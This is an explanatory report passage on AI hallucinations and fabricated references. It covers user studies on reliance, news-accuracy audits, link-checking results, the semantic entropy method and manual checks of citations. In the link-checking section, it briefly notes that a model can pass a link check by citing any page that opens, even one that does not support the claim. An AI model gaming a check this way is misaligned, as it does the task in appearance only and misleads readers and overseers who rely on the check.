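General caution can also make people rely less on good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that gave guidance without stating the answer. Their 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated the number of beans in a jar. The measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but in most cases they also reduced reliance on good advice. The researchers deliberately excluded factual questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about fabrications.

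### Sources and explanations

Real sources did better than confidence displays in an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions based on books of surprising facts. Most people in a pilot study had got these questions wrong. A fictional assistant answered half of them correctly, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web.

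| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Decisions that were correct | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Average time per question | 58 seconds | 64 seconds | 79 seconds | 82 seconds |

The last two rows average the published results for right and wrong answers. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A general increase in suspicion can't explain this, because it would have made people accept fewer right answers too. People took about 20 seconds longer per question when they had sources. However, when an answer had both an explanation and sources, people accepted nearly as many wrong answers as they did with neither.

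Even when wrong answers came with sources alone, people accepted 68% of them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and only 45 opened one for all four answers that had them. People who opened a source for a wrong answer rejected the answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people clicked more often.

Sources also made people more confident in their final decisions, including when the assistant was wrong. People who were still wrong after seeing the sources may therefore have been harder to correct later.

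Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People could have caught these errors from the explanation alone, but they accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions might account for some of the gap.

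People use evidence more when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked people to judge an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. They could click to reveal two passages of evidence for each claim. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that describes the same experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the evidence less often when the system also gave a written explanation, which is consistent with the results for explanations in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. The tasks differed between the two experiments, so the format of the evidence may not fully explain the difference in how often people looked at it.

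### What retrieval changes

Suppose someone asks when a village library opened, and the date was not in the model's training data. Without retrieval, the model may invent a date, and the reader has no text to check it against. Retrieval might add to the model's input a local council page that gives the date as May 1987. If the model then answers 1978, the error is an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents a text the model was given, and anyone who opens the page can see the mistake.

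Retrieval doesn't convert every error in this way. The model might give the right date and add that the mayor cut the ribbon, a detail that is not on the page. In HalluHard, web search greatly reduced invented references, but much of the content attributed to real references remained unsupported. Readers can catch such errors only if the link opens a relevant page and they read it.

Public broadcasters found many sourcing faults when they tested assistants on news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The union and the BBC found some improvement since an earlier BBC study.

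According to Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses*, 45% of about 3,000 AI assistants' news answers had a significant flaw. Serious sourcing errors appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies or outdated facts in 20%. About three quarters of Gemini's answers had significant problems, largely because of missing or incorrect citations.

The 20% includes outdated facts, so the share with invented details must be lower, though the summary doesn't separate the two. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists several ways a citation can fail, including an invented link, a source that is hard to access, and a false claim about what the source contains. Trained journalists found these faults by looking for them, and the study doesn't show how many an ordinary reader would notice. The study also covers assistants from 2025, and the EBU (2025) stressed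 the need for continued monitoring because AI was developing so fast.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often links from ten systems fail. They used software to try to open each page. If a page didn't open, the software looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. The researchers called the link stale if there was a copy, since the page had once existed. Otherwise, they classed the link as hallucinated.

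Between 5% and 18% of links didn't open, depending on the system, and between 3% and 13% were classed as hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which makes many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rates of both. In OpenAI's version, 10% of links were dead, but about two thirds of those had once worked. For four other OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests the models generated the addresses instead of copying them from search results. The sample for each of these four models had only about 300 to 400 links.

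The archive misses some real pages, so a few links classed as hallucinated may have been stale. The share of links that didn't open also varied by subject. In a larger set of questions from specialists, it was 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in healthcare, compared with 4% in mathematics.

Rao and colleagues then let three models use the link checker while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site blocked it or required payment. The small model GPT-5-nano benefited less because it kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged.

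Checking that cited links open is an easy way to remove made-up links before a reader sees them. But a model can pass this check by citing any page that opens, so a working link is no evidence that the page supports the claim.

### Comparing several answers

Software can also look for signs of guessing without consulting any source. One such method, semantic entropy, relies on the fact that a model tends to change its answer when it is guessing. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect arbitrary wrong answers in a 2024 *Nature* paper. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes that it works without being given the correct answers.

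The software sends the model the same question several times, with the usual randomness in its word choice, and then groups the answers by meaning. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, describes the usual rule: two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. If the question is about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group. "She was born in Ohio in 1912" implies "She was born in 1912", but not the reverse, so they go in different groups.

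*HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark, gives a simple version of the calculation. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the software collects ten answers. If all ten mean the same thing, there is one group with p = 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so H = 0.

If the answers split into groups of four, three and three, then with natural logarithms

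H = −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09

The highest value for ten answers is log 10, or about 2.30, when no two agree. A developer picks a threshold, and the software flags or withholds answers to questions that score above it. Some versions, including the one in *OpenHalDet*, weight answers by how likely the model was to produce them instead of counting them equally.

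Word probabilities can make a model look uncertain when only its wording varies. Grouping answers by meaning solves this problem. Ten correct answers in ten different wordings form a single group, so their entropy is zero.

The formula does not account for whether the answers are true. If a model generates the same wrong answer ten times, such as that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, H is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. This can happen when the model has learned a false association or a common myth, and collecting a hundred answers instead of ten would not help. Methods of this kind therefore give the most reassuring scores to the falsehoods that a model repeats most consistently, a limitation that *SpanUQ* also reports.

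The method can also raise false alarms when a question has several right answers. If someone asks for a paper on a topic and the model names ten different real papers, H reaches its maximum of 2.30. A question with only one right answer, such as who wrote the paper with a particular title, would be better for checking a reference.

How well semantic entropy works depends on the test. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A combination of 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825 in its best run. That result comes from the developers of the combined method and may not carry over to other questions. Still, it suggests that disagreement between answers reveals only some of the errors.

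*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method always requires several answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions can take up to 90 comparisons. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes successors called probes, which are small programs that require less computation. They estimate uncertainty from a model's internal activity, so they don't need repeated answers, but they need access to the model's inner workings.

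For more recent models, the best evidence comes from the simpler consistency check by Kalai and colleagues, which compares only two answers. It prevented many wrong answers but also some correct ones. Comparing references from several models works on the same principle and fails in the same way if the models share a mistake.

### Checking by hand

No automatic method settles whether a particular claim is true, so a person has to check the important ones. The steps below for checking a reference are listed quickest first.

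1. Search for the exact title in a scholarly index, or for the case in a legal database. A full record from the publisher or court is good evidence that the work exists. A bare entry in Google Scholar is weaker, because some entries exist only because other papers cite them. Finding nothing is a warning but not proof, since no index is complete.
2. Open the DOI or link and compare the title, authors and year. If they match, the work exists and the details are right. If the link leads to a different work, the identifier is wrong, but the cited work may still exist.
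3. If there is still no trace of an article, look up the journal's contents for the volume and page. If another article occupies those pages, the reference is wrong as given, and with no record of the title anywhere it is almost certainly invented.
4. If a web page doesn't open, look for it in the Wayback Machine. An archived copy proves that the page existed and may allow the reader to check the claim. The absence of a copy suggests an invented address but doesn't prove it.
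5. Find the passage that is supposed to support the claim and read it. None of the earlier steps shows whether the source supports the claim.

Even when a cited work exists, it helps to check that it supports the claim, because many of the court cases in Charlotin's database involve real authorities cited for points they don't support.

A reader can check a quotation by searching the source for six or eight consecutive words from it. If the words appear, the wording is genuine, and the surrounding sentences show whether the author is stating a view or describing someone else's. If the words appear only on other websites, that proves only that people repeat them. If a complete, searchable text doesn't contain the words, the quotation is not in that edition as worded. A poor scan or a translation can hide a genuine quotation, so in those cases the reader has to find the passage by page or chapter.

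Readers can check a statistic by tracing it to the organisation that produced it. A news article with the same number shows only that someone else reported it. They can then compare the claim with the original on the unit, the year, the population and what the percentage is a share of. If these match, the claim reports the source correctly, though the source may still be wrong. An accurate number can also mislead without its definition. The failure rates in Naser's audit, for example, would mislead readers who didn't know the pass mark. Simple arithmetic sometimes exposes an error before any search, as with the populations of Brazil and South America.

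Each check in the experiment by Mei and colleagues took about three minutes, so checking 20 references at that pace would take an hour. A reader with less time should start with the claims that would do the most harm if false, rather than those that sound least plausible, because invented details often sound plausible.

### Tests on people and tests on models

| Remedy | Tested on | Effect on false answers or links | Cost |
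|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 404 people | Rejected 48% of the time instead of 33% | Less willingness to use the system |
| Confidence signs | 5,151 people | High confidence made them more believable | Low confidence made true answers less believable |
| Scores, diagrams and shaded words | 192 people | No gain in overall accuracy | Diagrams reduced checking |
| Ranked list of passages to check | 18 people | More checks spent on real errors | Less attention to unmarked text |
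| Real sources without explanations | 308 people | Accepted 68% of the time instead of 78% | About 20 seconds per question |
| Automatic link checking | 3 main models | Dead links fell below 1% | Up to a fifth of links unclassified |
| Two-answer consistency check | 4 models | Wrong answers fell by a third to more than two thirds | Fewer correct answers |
| Semantic entropy | Models | AUC of 0.595 on one benchmark | Several answers per question |

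Nahar, Lee and colleagues found that requiring people to search the web also helped them tell subtle fabrications from genuine answers. Their study is the closest test of checking by hand, but nobody in these experiments followed the full procedure for checking references, quotations and statistics.

Software that acts before the reader sees an answer can be evaluated almost entirely with tests on models, because its effect doesn't depend on how careful the reader is. If a consistency check replaces a false guess with "I don't know", the reader sees one fewer false statement. Scoring rules that reward abstention would also reduce the number of false statements readers see if those rules led developers to release models that guess less.

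Software that marks doubtful passages also has to be tested on people, because a correct mark helps only if the reader responds to it, and a missing mark may discourage checking. Readers did best when they were given real sources, but the conditions were favourable because every link in that experiment was real and relevant. A stricter test would mix real and invented references, mark the doubtful ones for half of the readers, and count how many invented references each group accepted.
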